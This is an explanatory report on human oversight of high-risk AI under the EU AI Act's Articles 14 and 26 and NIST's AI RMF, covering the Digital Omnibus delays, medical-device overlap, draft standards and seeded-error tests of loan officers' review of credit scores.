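According to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission was supposed to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026. It released only a draft, in May, and later moved the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded report that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December.

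Even the final guidelines will not bind anyone, because only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. Regulators will probably still start from the guidelines, so a bank that disagrees should be ready to defend its reasoning. The duties for high-risk credit scoring do not apply yet, and the European Commission notes that some older systems will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Article 22 already applies to the bank's decisions, however old its software is.

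## Article 14 of the EU AI Act, duty by duty

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to appoint those people. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, postponed both articles but did not change their wording.

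### Design, aim and division of labour

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A provider therefore can't comply just by having experts examine the model before launch. The Act doesn't define "effectively", so this central requirement is open to interpretation.

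Paragraph 2 requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Having a loan officer check a model's scores therefore does not excuse a provider for training the model on bad data.

The aim also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions. Suppose the instructions for the loan-scoring system require an officer to read the file before confirming a refusal. Officers with 29 seconds per file will predictably stop reading,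 so confirming unread files is arguably misuse that the provider must design against. No court has yet ruled on this interpretation.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Software that sends credit refusals unless someone intervenes needs stronger controls than software that waits for a person to approve them. Mortgage decisions probably justify closer oversight than decisions about small overdrafts.

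The provider can build these measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The supplier of the loan-scoring system might build in an override button and a display of the reasons for each score, and specify how many files an officer may handle in a day. Built-in measures work the same way for every customer, while those left to the deployer depend on each bank's budget and managers. Paragraph 3 does not stop a supplier from leaving most oversight measures to its customers, but paragraph 1 still requires a design that people can oversee.

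### Five abilities for the overseer

Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider must supply the system in a form that makes them possible. The paragraph refers to overseers in the plural, which seems to let a bank divide these abilities among its loan officers, the team that maintains the model and a manager.

Point (a) covers understanding what the system can and can't do, and monitoring it for anomalies and malfunctions. The supplier would have to tell the bank what kinds of borrower the model was trained on, how often it errs for different groups, and where it is unreliable, such as for applicants with credit histories abroad. Monitoring also requires looking at many files together, for example in a daily chart of refusals by type of applicant, which would show if a data fault had doubled refusals of self-employed people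 overnight.

Under point (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a person decides after seeing software's recommendation. A supplier could perhaps satisfy this wording with an on-screen notice, but people who are aware of the bias don't necessarily resist it. The AI-trained doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues still followed flawed advice. The loan-scoring system might counter the bias better by mixing in test files with known errors, as X-ray screening software does.

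Under point (c), overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 9% should mean that about nine of every 100 such applicants would fail to repay within a stated period. The officer needs to know that period, the cut-off, the main factors behind the score and how uncertain it is. If the plausible range is 5% to 14%, the applicant may well belong below the 8% cut-off, but an officer who sees only "9%, refuse" can't know that. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, so it doesn't clearly require an explanation of every score.

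Point (d) gives the overseer the power to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In the bank, an officer would need a way to:

- decide an unusual application without a score
- replace a proposed refusal with an approval
- reopen a case after the letter has gone out.

The software also has to pass on the officer's decision, so that the applicant receives it and other departments stop using the old one. The traffic-light system in HIIG's case study, where front-desk staff had no authority over red cases, would be hard to reconcile with point (d) unless somebody else could override the system in those cases.

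Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or halting it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. For a bank's loan-scoring system, that would mean holding unsent letters and passing new applications to loan officers. Treating every unscored application as a refusal would not be a safe state. The bank would probably give the button to a manager, since a single officer shouldn't be able to halt all its lending.

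A safe state is harder to define for the sepsis alert. Nurses who are used to the alerts may assume that no alert means no sepsis, so the hospital would need a visible notice on every ward that the software is off, and a plan for checking patients without it.

### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. For example, cameras at a stadium entrance might compare people coming in with a list of banned supporters. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

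Both of these people are gates in Baum and Laux's sense, because nothing may happen without them. Article 14 doesn't require gates for other systems. It allows a bank's software, for example, to send refusals automatically if somebody can intervene, though Article 22 of the GDPR may still forbid it.

The benefit of a second person depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each checker rejects 60% of wrong matches and 2% of correct ones, like the loan officer in the earlier table. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 16% of wrong matches (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one checker. They will also lose about 4% of correct matches, since either can reject one. In practice both look at the same pair of similar faces, so their mistakes will overlap and they will confirm somewhere between 16% and 40% of wrong matches. The word "separately" matters because a second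 checker who sees the first one's answer may repeat it.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect. But they can't exempt themselves, because the exception has to come from legislation. Under Article 26, police also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a system that identifies people after the event, such as from recorded footage.

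### The deployer's side: Article 26

The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Competence and training contribute to epistemic access, and authority contributes to causal power, which are two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Support could include enough time to stay attentive, but the text doesn't mention time, caseloads or pay. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a bank that pays its officers per file closed would not clearly breach it.

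The Omnibus weakened a related, more general duty on AI literacy. Since July 2026, providers and deployers only have to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Article 26 will set a stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems, but it doesn't apply yet.

Deployers must also follow the supplier's instructions for use, which the Act requires to describe the system's accuracy and its oversight measures. If the supplier writes that an officer must read the whole file before each refusal, a bank using the system has to arrange for that. The bank must appoint suitable overseers even if the instructions contain little detail. In June 2026 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a warning that many deployers wrongly treat such matters as "the vendor's job". They will need evidence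 of how they use and monitor each system, and of how they escalate problems.

Some of that evidence will come from logs. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers must also keep any logs they control, according to the text of Article 16 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. If the logs include the officers' actions, they can show that one officer confirmed 1,000 scores in a day or overrode none in a month. But six months is short for judging loans, because a borrower may stop paying two years into the loan. Banks must keep the logs with the records they hold under financial services law, which may mean keeping them longer.

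The bank must monitor the system in line with the instructions. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the supplier or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. A sudden fall in approvals for one nationality could be such a reason. The bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. That provision refers only to monitoring, so the duty to suspend a dangerous system appears to remain.

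Deployers that use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people that they are using it. A refused applicant may first learn from this notice that there is a score they could contest.

### No required catch rate

Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to do it. Neither article sets a minimum share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch or requires anyone to measure that share. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but this applies to the software alone. A bank could have the right controls, training records and job descriptions while its officers corrected only 5% of wrong scores. A regulator who objected would have to argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a system, or that the officers lack the necessary competence or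 support.

A fixed rate would have its own problems. The supplier doesn't control a bank's caseload or staff, so it could hardly promise that officers will catch 60% of errors. If errors are rare, the bank would have few from which to calculate the rate. A target for catching errors would also reward officers who overturn everything, unless the law limited how many correct outputs they may reverse.

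More detail may come. The amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, now including Article 26. A draft European standard also deals with oversight.

### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started. It delayed those duties, which cover the loan-scoring system, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in products under Annex I, which include medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028.

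Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation's preamble, one unit on the market is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If a supplier lawfully sells a single copy of a loan-scoring product in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 14, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so banks that use the product would also be exempt from Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

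The regulation doesn't say whether retraining a model on newer loans is a significant change. A supplier might also hesitate to improve an old product's override screen if the redesign could make the product subject to all the duties.

### Was the delay justified?

The official case for the delay is that technical standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise the rules. According to the preamble, starting on time would have raised costs by more than keeping the original date was worth. For Article 14 this is a reasonable concern. A supplier that had to guess what "effectively" means might have built one interface in 2026 and then had to replace it when the standard appeared. Regulators in different countries might also have judged the same product differently.

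Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* calls the legal certainty of fixed dates welcome. Fixed dates also carry a risk, because unless lawmakers grant another extension, the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that businesses have more time but not materially less work.

The lack of technical standards is a weaker reason to delay deployers' duties. A bank doesn't need a standard to give a trained officer the authority to overturn a score, but the Omnibus postponed that duty too. Without the postponement, the bank would have lacked proper instructions from its supplier. That is a reason to delay the duty to follow them, but not obviously the rest of Article 26.

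Loan applicants are among the people the delay may harm. A bank that decides 1,000 applications each working day will decide about 336,000 in the extra 16 months. If Article 14 had given it a check as good as the officer in the first row of the earlier table, who removes a net 11 errors per 1,000 cases, the delay would mean roughly 3,700 more wrong decisions at that bank. A poor check could have added errors instead, so nobody knows the real figure. The exemption for older systems is probably the more serious objection, because it permanently exempts every product that reaches the market during the delay.

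The timing was also unfair to organisations that had prepared. In comments to the Council of the EU, Finland had asked for sufficient notice well before August 2026 and opposed additions that might delay the bill. The final text appeared only on 24 July, so careful companies had to spend money on meeting the old date that companies counting on a postponement did not.

### Medical software under two laws

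Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), such an AI tool is high-risk under the AI Act if the MDR requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. The MDR requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so an AI-based sepsis alert would almost certainly be high-risk.

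The boundary is less clear for AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into draft medical notes. Some assessments held that a scribe might not be a medical device at all if a doctor reviews and confirms each draft. Legal 500 describes a shift towards treating scribes as devices, and even as devices that need outside assessment. A doctor's review can thus affect whether software counts as a device, although it can't take a device out of the high-risk category. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports manufacturers' complaints that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems could create uncertainty about the status of software that mixes fixed rules with AI.

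A manufacturer covered by both the MDR and the AI Act goes through one assessment under the MDR's procedure, in which the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14. Existing notified bodies for medical devices may do this under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB, an association of these bodies, fears that they may have to start designation from scratch, and is uneasy that the extension is only one year. The assessment concerns the manufacturer's product, and whether nurses have time to respond to its alerts is a matter for the hospital under Article 26.

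To reduce duplication, the Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit certain AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, but it has no counterpart to Article 14's points on automation bias and overriding an output, so it would be hard to show that the MDR already gives equal protection on oversight.

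MedTech Europe (2026), the device manufacturers' trade association, argued for putting the AI requirements into device law to avoid overlapping obligations. Medical Device Network reported that the European Parliament voted for this on 26 March 2026, but quoted a commentator who expected a "disorderly transition". In April, *AI Act Updates Risk ‘Consumer Harm’ From Medical Devices* (Underwood, 2026) reported that civil society groups opposed the change. The Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed, according to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*. Machinery makers did get their exemption, and the Commission will write AI requirements into the machinery rules instead.

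The dispute is now about a revision of the MDR that the Commission proposed in December 2025. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, says the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework. A specialist quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, expects the AI Act's requirements to move, in effect, into an annex of the MDR. If medical devices were treated like machinery, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply to them directly. The Commission could write an equivalent of Article 14 for manufacturers, but the hospital's duty to appoint overseers would also need a replacement.

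On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for AI devices and asked the Commission for tailored rules, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Both the TÜV-Verband and MedTech Europe have a financial interest in the issue, because the former's members earn money from such assessments and the latter's members pay for them.

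The committee's position is not law, and the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text.

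## Testing whether oversight works

Article 14 requires a system that people can "effectively" oversee, but a regulator can't enforce this without a way to check it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests, ranging from checklists completed by an auditor to experiments that researchers run with the people who will oversee the system.

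### Checklists and experiments

The paper gives three sample checklist items: someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust software too much, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. A bank could satisfy all three by showing a slide, running a course and installing a button. A small lender can afford this, and every auditor can apply the same list. But the checklist only confirms that the bank has made preparations. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues would have passed the training item, and flawed advice still misled them.

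It is also hard to make a checklist complete. It could cover the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, in any amount of detail. Nobody has settled how often auditors should repeat the check, or whether evidence of failure should trigger a new one.

In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers count how many bad outputs the overseers notice and how many they replace with the right decision. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by showing half of the loan officers the reasons for each score. Experiments give direct evidence, but they require people who know how to run them, and one study is often not enough. The results may not apply to another bank, or even to the same bank after a software update or a change of staff.

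Some requirements are difficult to test by either method. Fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once, so there is no agreed way to mark an officer's decisions as right or wrong. Awareness of automation bias is hard to measure because it is a state of mind. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best available, and small firms might avoid AI because they can't tell whether they comply.

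One compromise they suggest is to start with a checklist and add an experiment if the results are not clear enough. However, an inattentive team with complete paperwork would get a clear result from the checklist, so no experiment would follow. It would be safer to require experiments wherever a missed error could do serious harm.

### The draft European standard

A harmonised standard could supply some of the missing detail. This is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of legal conformity once the EU's Official Journal cites it. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the page for the draft from the British standards body BSI, describes it as primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It therefore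 mainly addresses the company that supplies the loan-scoring software. If the bank only uses that software, the standard is unlikely to settle whether the bank's officers have enough time.

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of the draft, gives the topics but not the requirements. The first topics are risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe". For the bank, one scenario might be a data fault that makes the software refuse every self-employed applicant. If refusal letters go out each evening, somebody has to notice the fault by then, so a monthly review would be too late. For the sepsis alert, the available time might be an hour or two. Other headings cover "overload and conflict" and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

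The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories:

- Retrospective review would presumably include a credit manager's study of last month's refusals.
- Alert-triggered intervention brings in a person when something sets off an alert, such as a sudden rise in refusals.
- Continuous monitoring suits a process that somebody has to watch as it runs.

None of these headings mentions a person who approves every case, as the loan officer does. The only one that clearly points to compulsory review before use concerns remote biometric identification, where the draft covers "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" and ways to keep reviewers independent.

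Another part covers measures that the supplier leaves to the deployer, and has a heading on "limitations on residual risk". This may limit how much risk a supplier can pass on to a bank's staff, which Article 14 does not clearly do.

The draft has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and for testing for it, so it goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness. But both clauses fit on a single page, so they can hardly set out a detailed test with sample sizes and pass marks.

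The draft also treats disregard, override, reverse and safe state as separate functions, which is useful because a system can pass on one and fail on another. At the bank, a tester could try each function and check what the applicant receives.

### How far the standard has got

In February 2026, human oversight was still covered in the same draft standard as logging and transparency, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By July, human oversight had its own part, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from Portail Qualité. BSI published the draft for comment on 30 July, and DIN took comments in Germany until 7 October.

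No published harmonised standard yet gives a presumption of conformity with Article 14. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's research service counted one published harmonised standard and listed the rest as still in development. The published standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox.

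EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the oversight standard might take. According to ETUC, the public enquiry on EN 18286 closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, but the Official Journal cited a finished version about nine months later. At the same pace, the oversight standard would be ready around July 2027, five months before the duties for loan scoring begin, leaving suppliers little time to redesign a product.

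To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that key AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. The first edition could therefore include an automation-bias test even if a psychologist had pointed out during the enquiry that it was too weak.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work because ongoing projects are confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness.

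### Guidance that is already available

A guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) describes a way to test oversight. The supplier builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether staff notice. In one example, the software proposes an amount of public aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range.

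The EDPS's 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, written for EU institutions, is broader. It includes regularly injecting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. It also includes measuring error detection and override frequency, auditing a set share of decision logs (the suggested share is 10%), and periodically testing how operators decide without the software. A bank could use that last test to find out whether its officers are losing the skill to judge a file and whether the software improves their decisions at all.

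The two bodies differ on where to plant the errors. AESIA would allow the forced-error mode only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real mistake. The EDPS accepts injecting errors regularly as long as this would not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. A separate test environment is safer, but staff know they are being tested and will probably look harder than usual, so the result is likely to overstate how well they normally catch errors. Planting errors in everyday work gives a more realistic figure, provided no real applicant's file is involved.

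In high-risk uses, AESIA also prefers that a person validate each action, even when the volume is high, rather than reverse decisions after the software has acted. This advice fits poorly with the evidence on rubber-stamping, and the bank would need many more officers to follow it properly.

ISO/IEC 42105 is a planned international standard on human oversight, which ETUC describes as covering human control and monitoring of AI systems. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) records a draft from November 2025 that is titled only as "guidance". The standard was still in development in July 2026, and Portail Qualité lists it as an international project rather than a European one. Following it might help a bank organise its oversight, but would not by itself create a presumption that the bank or its supplier complies with the AI Act.

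The Spanish guide and the EDPS checklist have no such effect either. AESIA calls its guide non-binding and plans to update it for the Digital Omnibus, while the EDPS says its checklist is not a formal compliance tool. Both are still more useful to a bank than the unfinished standard, because they describe tests the bank can run now.

### A seeded-error test for the bank

Suppose the bank wants to measure h and f from the earlier error formula, where h is the share of wrong outputs that officers correct and f is the share of right outputs that they overturn. Ordinary applications rarely reveal whether a decision was right, so the bank has to plant files for which it knows the answer.

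To make a wrong output, the bank takes a closed file with a strong case for approval, changes the name and other identifying details, and drops a digit from the salary in the software's input. The score rises from 4% to 9% and the software proposes refusal. The payslip in the file still shows the full salary, so an officer who reads the file can catch the mistake. The bank also plants files with correct proposals because it needs them to identify wrong overrides. It blocks all letters and payments for the planted files.

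The bank tells officers that test files exist but not which ones they are. Over three months, with about 63,000 real applications, it adds 100 files with wrong proposals and 400 with correct ones. Officers therefore get about eight test files a day, including one or two with wrong proposals. If the software already makes 50 mistakes a day, the planted errors hardly change how often officers see a wrong proposal, so they should be about as alert as usual. At three minutes per file, the test takes 25 hours of staff time.

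Suppose officers correct 60 of the 100 wrong proposals. The estimate of h is 60%, but another 100 files might have given 55% or 66%. A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval, where n is the number of wrong files, is:

h ± 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

| Wrong files planted | Corrected | 95% confidence interval for h |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 41% to 79% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

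Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many files. With 25 files, the bank can't tell whether its officers catch most errors or fewer than half. Even 100 files are too few to rank individual officers. If ten officers get ten wrong files each, one who corrects six could have a true correction rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. This range is calculated with the Wilson method, which works better for small samples.

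Suppose officers also overturn 8 of the 400 correct proposals, so f is 2%, with a Wilson interval from about 1.0% to 3.9%. This uncertainty matters more than the uncertainty in h, even though the interval looks narrow. On these estimates, review helps only if the software's error rate is above 3.2%. Allowing for the uncertainty in both h and f, the threshold could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 6.3%, so if the software is wrong in 5% of cases, the test has not shown that the officers do more good than harm.

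To narrow that range, the bank needs more correct files, because most of the uncertainty comes from f. Planting ten times as many wrong files would barely help. With 1,200 correct files and the same rates, the break-even point would lie between about 2.1% and 4.9%, so even the top of the range would be just below the software's 5%. The whole test would take 65 hours, which is modest if the review itself takes 50 hours a day.

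The result holds only for errors like those in the test. If all 100 wrong files have a digit missing from the salary, the bank learns only how well its officers spot missing digits. It should vary the mistakes and include wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals. But if it splits the 100 files equally between the two, each estimate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Planting data errors also can't test whether officers notice that the model treats a group unfairly, since no single file shows this. To test whether anyone notices, the bank would have to simulate a pattern of unfair decisions across many files and see if the team that monitors aggregate results reports it. The bank could test the officers' own treatment of groups by giving different officers files that are identical except for the applicant's nationality.

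A count of corrections should include only cases where the officer reached the right decision. An officer who distrusts a refusal and asks for more documents has noticed a problem but not yet solved it. The bank could count these cases separately to learn whether its officers mainly need help noticing errors or resolving them.

### Reading the override rate

The override rate is much cheaper to measure, because the bank only has to compare what the software proposed with what the officer decided. AESIA recommends recording both. But the rate mixes justified overrides with mistaken ones:

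override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Two banks can have the same override rate even when officers at one catch a much larger share of the software's errors. At the first bank, the software is wrong in 1% of cases, and officers correct 60% of its errors and overturn 0.5% of its correct outputs. At the second, the software is wrong in 10% of cases, and officers correct only 10% of its errors and overturn 0.1% of its correct outputs. Each bank records about 11 overrides per 1,000 applications, but after review about nine decisions per 1,000 are wrong at the first bank and 91 at the second.

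A high override rate is also hard to interpret. The EDPS treats frequent need for intervention as a sign that the system is deficient and not ready for use. That is often right, but officers also frequently override good software that they distrust. If managers set a minimum or maximum rate, officers can meet it by changing or confirming borderline cases, which makes the rate useless as a measure of their attention.

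The override rate becomes much more informative alongside a seeded-error test. Once the bank has estimates of h and f, it can rearrange the formula to estimate how often the software is wrong:

e = (override rate − f)/(h − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With 49 overrides per 1,000 applications, h at 60% and f at 2%, the software's estimated error rate is 5%. The estimate is rough, because an f of 1% would raise it to 6.6%. It also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If planted errors are easier to spot, officers catch fewer than 60% of the software's real errors, and its true error rate is higher than the estimate.

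Suppose the supplier updates the software and overrides fall from 49 to 26 per 1,000. If the officers are as attentive as before, the software's error rate has dropped to about 1%. If the software is no better, officers who used to correct 60% of its errors now correct only about 14%. A new test with 100 wrong files would distinguish the two, because officers would correct about 60 files if they are still attentive and about 14 if they are not. The bank may need to give inattentive officers fewer files or better information, while software that errs only 1% of the time is below the 3.2% break-even point and needs a narrower review.

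## NIST's GOVERN function and the assignment of oversight

A test with planted errors helps a bank only if someone is required to read the results and has the authority to act on them. The GOVERN function of NIST's AI RMF deals largely with assigning that authority. An organisation that follows it decides in advance who is accountable for an AI system, who may overrule it and how much risk is acceptable.

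### How the framework is built

The framework's core has four functions, 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result, such as having an inventory of AI systems, and leaves the method to the organisation. NIST says the subcategories are not a checklist, and that organisations can perform the functions in any order once they have a governance structure. Most would start with MAP, working out what a system is for and whom it could harm. They would then test and monitor the system under MEASURE and, under MANAGE, decide how to respond to the risks.

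GOVERN applies across the other three functions because they depend on decisions that only an organisation's leaders can make. Suppose a hospital finds under MEASURE that its sepsis alert misses eight of every 20 patients with sepsis. Staff can't say whether that is too many unless the hospital has set a risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. If it is too many, the hospital should already have decided who must lower the alert threshold or switch the software off.

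NIST's online Playbook suggests actions for putting the framework into practice, and NIST's profiles adapt the framework to a particular technology or sector. Both are voluntary, like the framework.

### Roles, training and responsibility at the top

Only one of GOVERN's 19 subcategories mentions oversight by name. GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that "define and differentiate" people's roles in human-AI configurations and in overseeing AI systems. A human-AI configuration is a division of work and authority between people and an AI system. Appendix C of the framework says these configurations can range from fully manual to fully autonomous. Software may make a decision itself, defer to an expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. Some software, such as a program that improves video compression, may need no human oversight.

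The appendix also warns that AI can amplify people's biases in some tasks, although a well-organised team of people and software may do better than either alone. That fits the mixed results of the experiments on radiologists and other professionals.

Differentiating the roles is the more useful part of GOVERN 3.2. In a bank, the loan officer, the analyst who monitors total refusals and the manager who can stop the software do separate jobs. If the bank calls all three jobs "oversight", each person may assume one of the others is looking for unfair patterns. The Playbook suggests setting proficiency standards and training for the people who operate a system and those who oversee it, and tracking problems that arise from how they work with it.

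NIST added a profile for chatbots and other generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, in July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The profile's proposed actions under GOVERN 3.2 include independent evaluations in proportion to the risk, a way for users to give feedback and seek recourse, and rules on acceptable use for each human-AI configuration. A hospital that gave its doctors a chatbot would therefore decide whether they may use it for a first diagnosis or only for a second opinion, and which questions it should refuse to answer.

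GOVERN 2 calls for people who are "empowered, responsible, and trained" to manage AI risks. Its three subcategories cover clear, documented roles and lines of communication; training for staff and partners; and executive responsibility for decisions about risk.

The last of these, GOVERN 2.3, partly addresses Elish's concern about moral crumple zones. If a hospital's executives have approved an alert that is right only one time in seven, they share responsibility when a nurse dismisses a real case. But this is an internal commitment and does not change whom a patient can sue or whom a licensing board can discipline.

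GOVERN doesn't address how many cases one person may review, how long each review should take or how staff earn bonuses. A bank could document every role and still leave its officer with 29 seconds per file. MANAGE 2.1 comes closer because it covers the resources needed to manage AI risks and workable non-AI alternatives. A bank that took this seriously would work out the cost of 50 hours of review a day before buying the scoring software, and compare that with lending without it.

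### Inventories, complaints and suppliers

Oversight depends on the routine administration that makes up much of GOVERN 1. Organisations should understand their legal duties, keep an inventory of their AI systems, match the amount of risk management to their risk tolerance, and decide how often to review the process. The inventory can be hard to compile because staff like the bank employees in HIIG's study may not know that they are using AI.

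GOVERN 1.7 covers retiring a system safely. If nurses have lost some of their skill at recognizing sepsis while relying on an alert, a hospital that removes the alert could miss more cases than it did before installing it. The hospital would first need to retrain staff or run manual screening alongside the alert for a while.

GOVERN 4, which concerns culture, calls for policies that encourage critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset", and for practices that help staff test systems, identify incidents and share information. An auditor would find the mindset hard to check but can look for policies that work against it. For example, a target that held staff to the software's forecast, like the one reported at UnitedHealth, would discourage critical thinking even if the written policy encouraged it.

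Under GOVERN 5, organisations collect feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system, and the team regularly incorporates "adjudicated" feedback into the design. Someone therefore has to decide whether each complaint is justified. If a bank reopens a refused application and finds that the software misread a foreign payslip, it needs to tell the people who maintain the software as well as correct the file.

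GOVERN 6 covers suppliers, and GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency plans in case a high-risk system or data source from another company fails. Many hospitals buy their sepsis alert as part of a larger records system. They may not be able to inspect the model, but they can plan how to screen patients when it stops working.

### From policy to the off switch

The MAP function also covers human oversight, as the organisation applies its general policies to a single system. MAP 2.2 covers documenting the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. MAP 3.4 covers operators' proficiency with the system's performance and trustworthiness. A hospital could check this by asking its nurses how many alerts in ten are correct. A nurse who answers "eight" when the true figure is between one and two has misunderstood how reliable the alerts are, even if she operates the software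 well.

MAP 3.5 calls for the organisation to define, assess and document its processes for human oversight in line with its GOVERN policies. The subcategory does not distinguish between kinds of assessment, so the bank's test with planted errors would count, but so would a meeting at which managers read through the procedure and approve it.

Several MEASURE items favour the more demanding kind. MEASURE 1.2 covers regular checks on the effectiveness of existing controls, such as a loan officer's review. MEASURE 1.3 involves independent assessors or internal experts who did not develop the system. MEASURE 2.3 calls for evidence of performance in conditions similar to those where the organisation will use the system. This matters because performance can fall short of a developer's figures, as when the Epic Sepsis Model did much worse at the University of Michigan than Epic had reported. MEASURE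 3.3 calls for ways for people to report problems and appeal outcomes, and for the organisation to use this feedback when it evaluates the system.

Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation should have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and the people responsible should know that this is their job. For a hospital alert, superseding could mean relying on a manual score for a particular patient, disengaging could mean silencing the alert on one ward, and deactivating would mean turning it off everywhere.

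MANAGE 2.4 applies only to AI systems that depart from their intended use, so it would have given nobody a reason to stop Robodebt, whose software averaged people's incomes exactly as the Australian government intended. An organisation would have to catch such a scheme under GOVERN 1.1, which covers legal requirements, or when it first decided whether to go ahead.

### A sepsis alert, role by role

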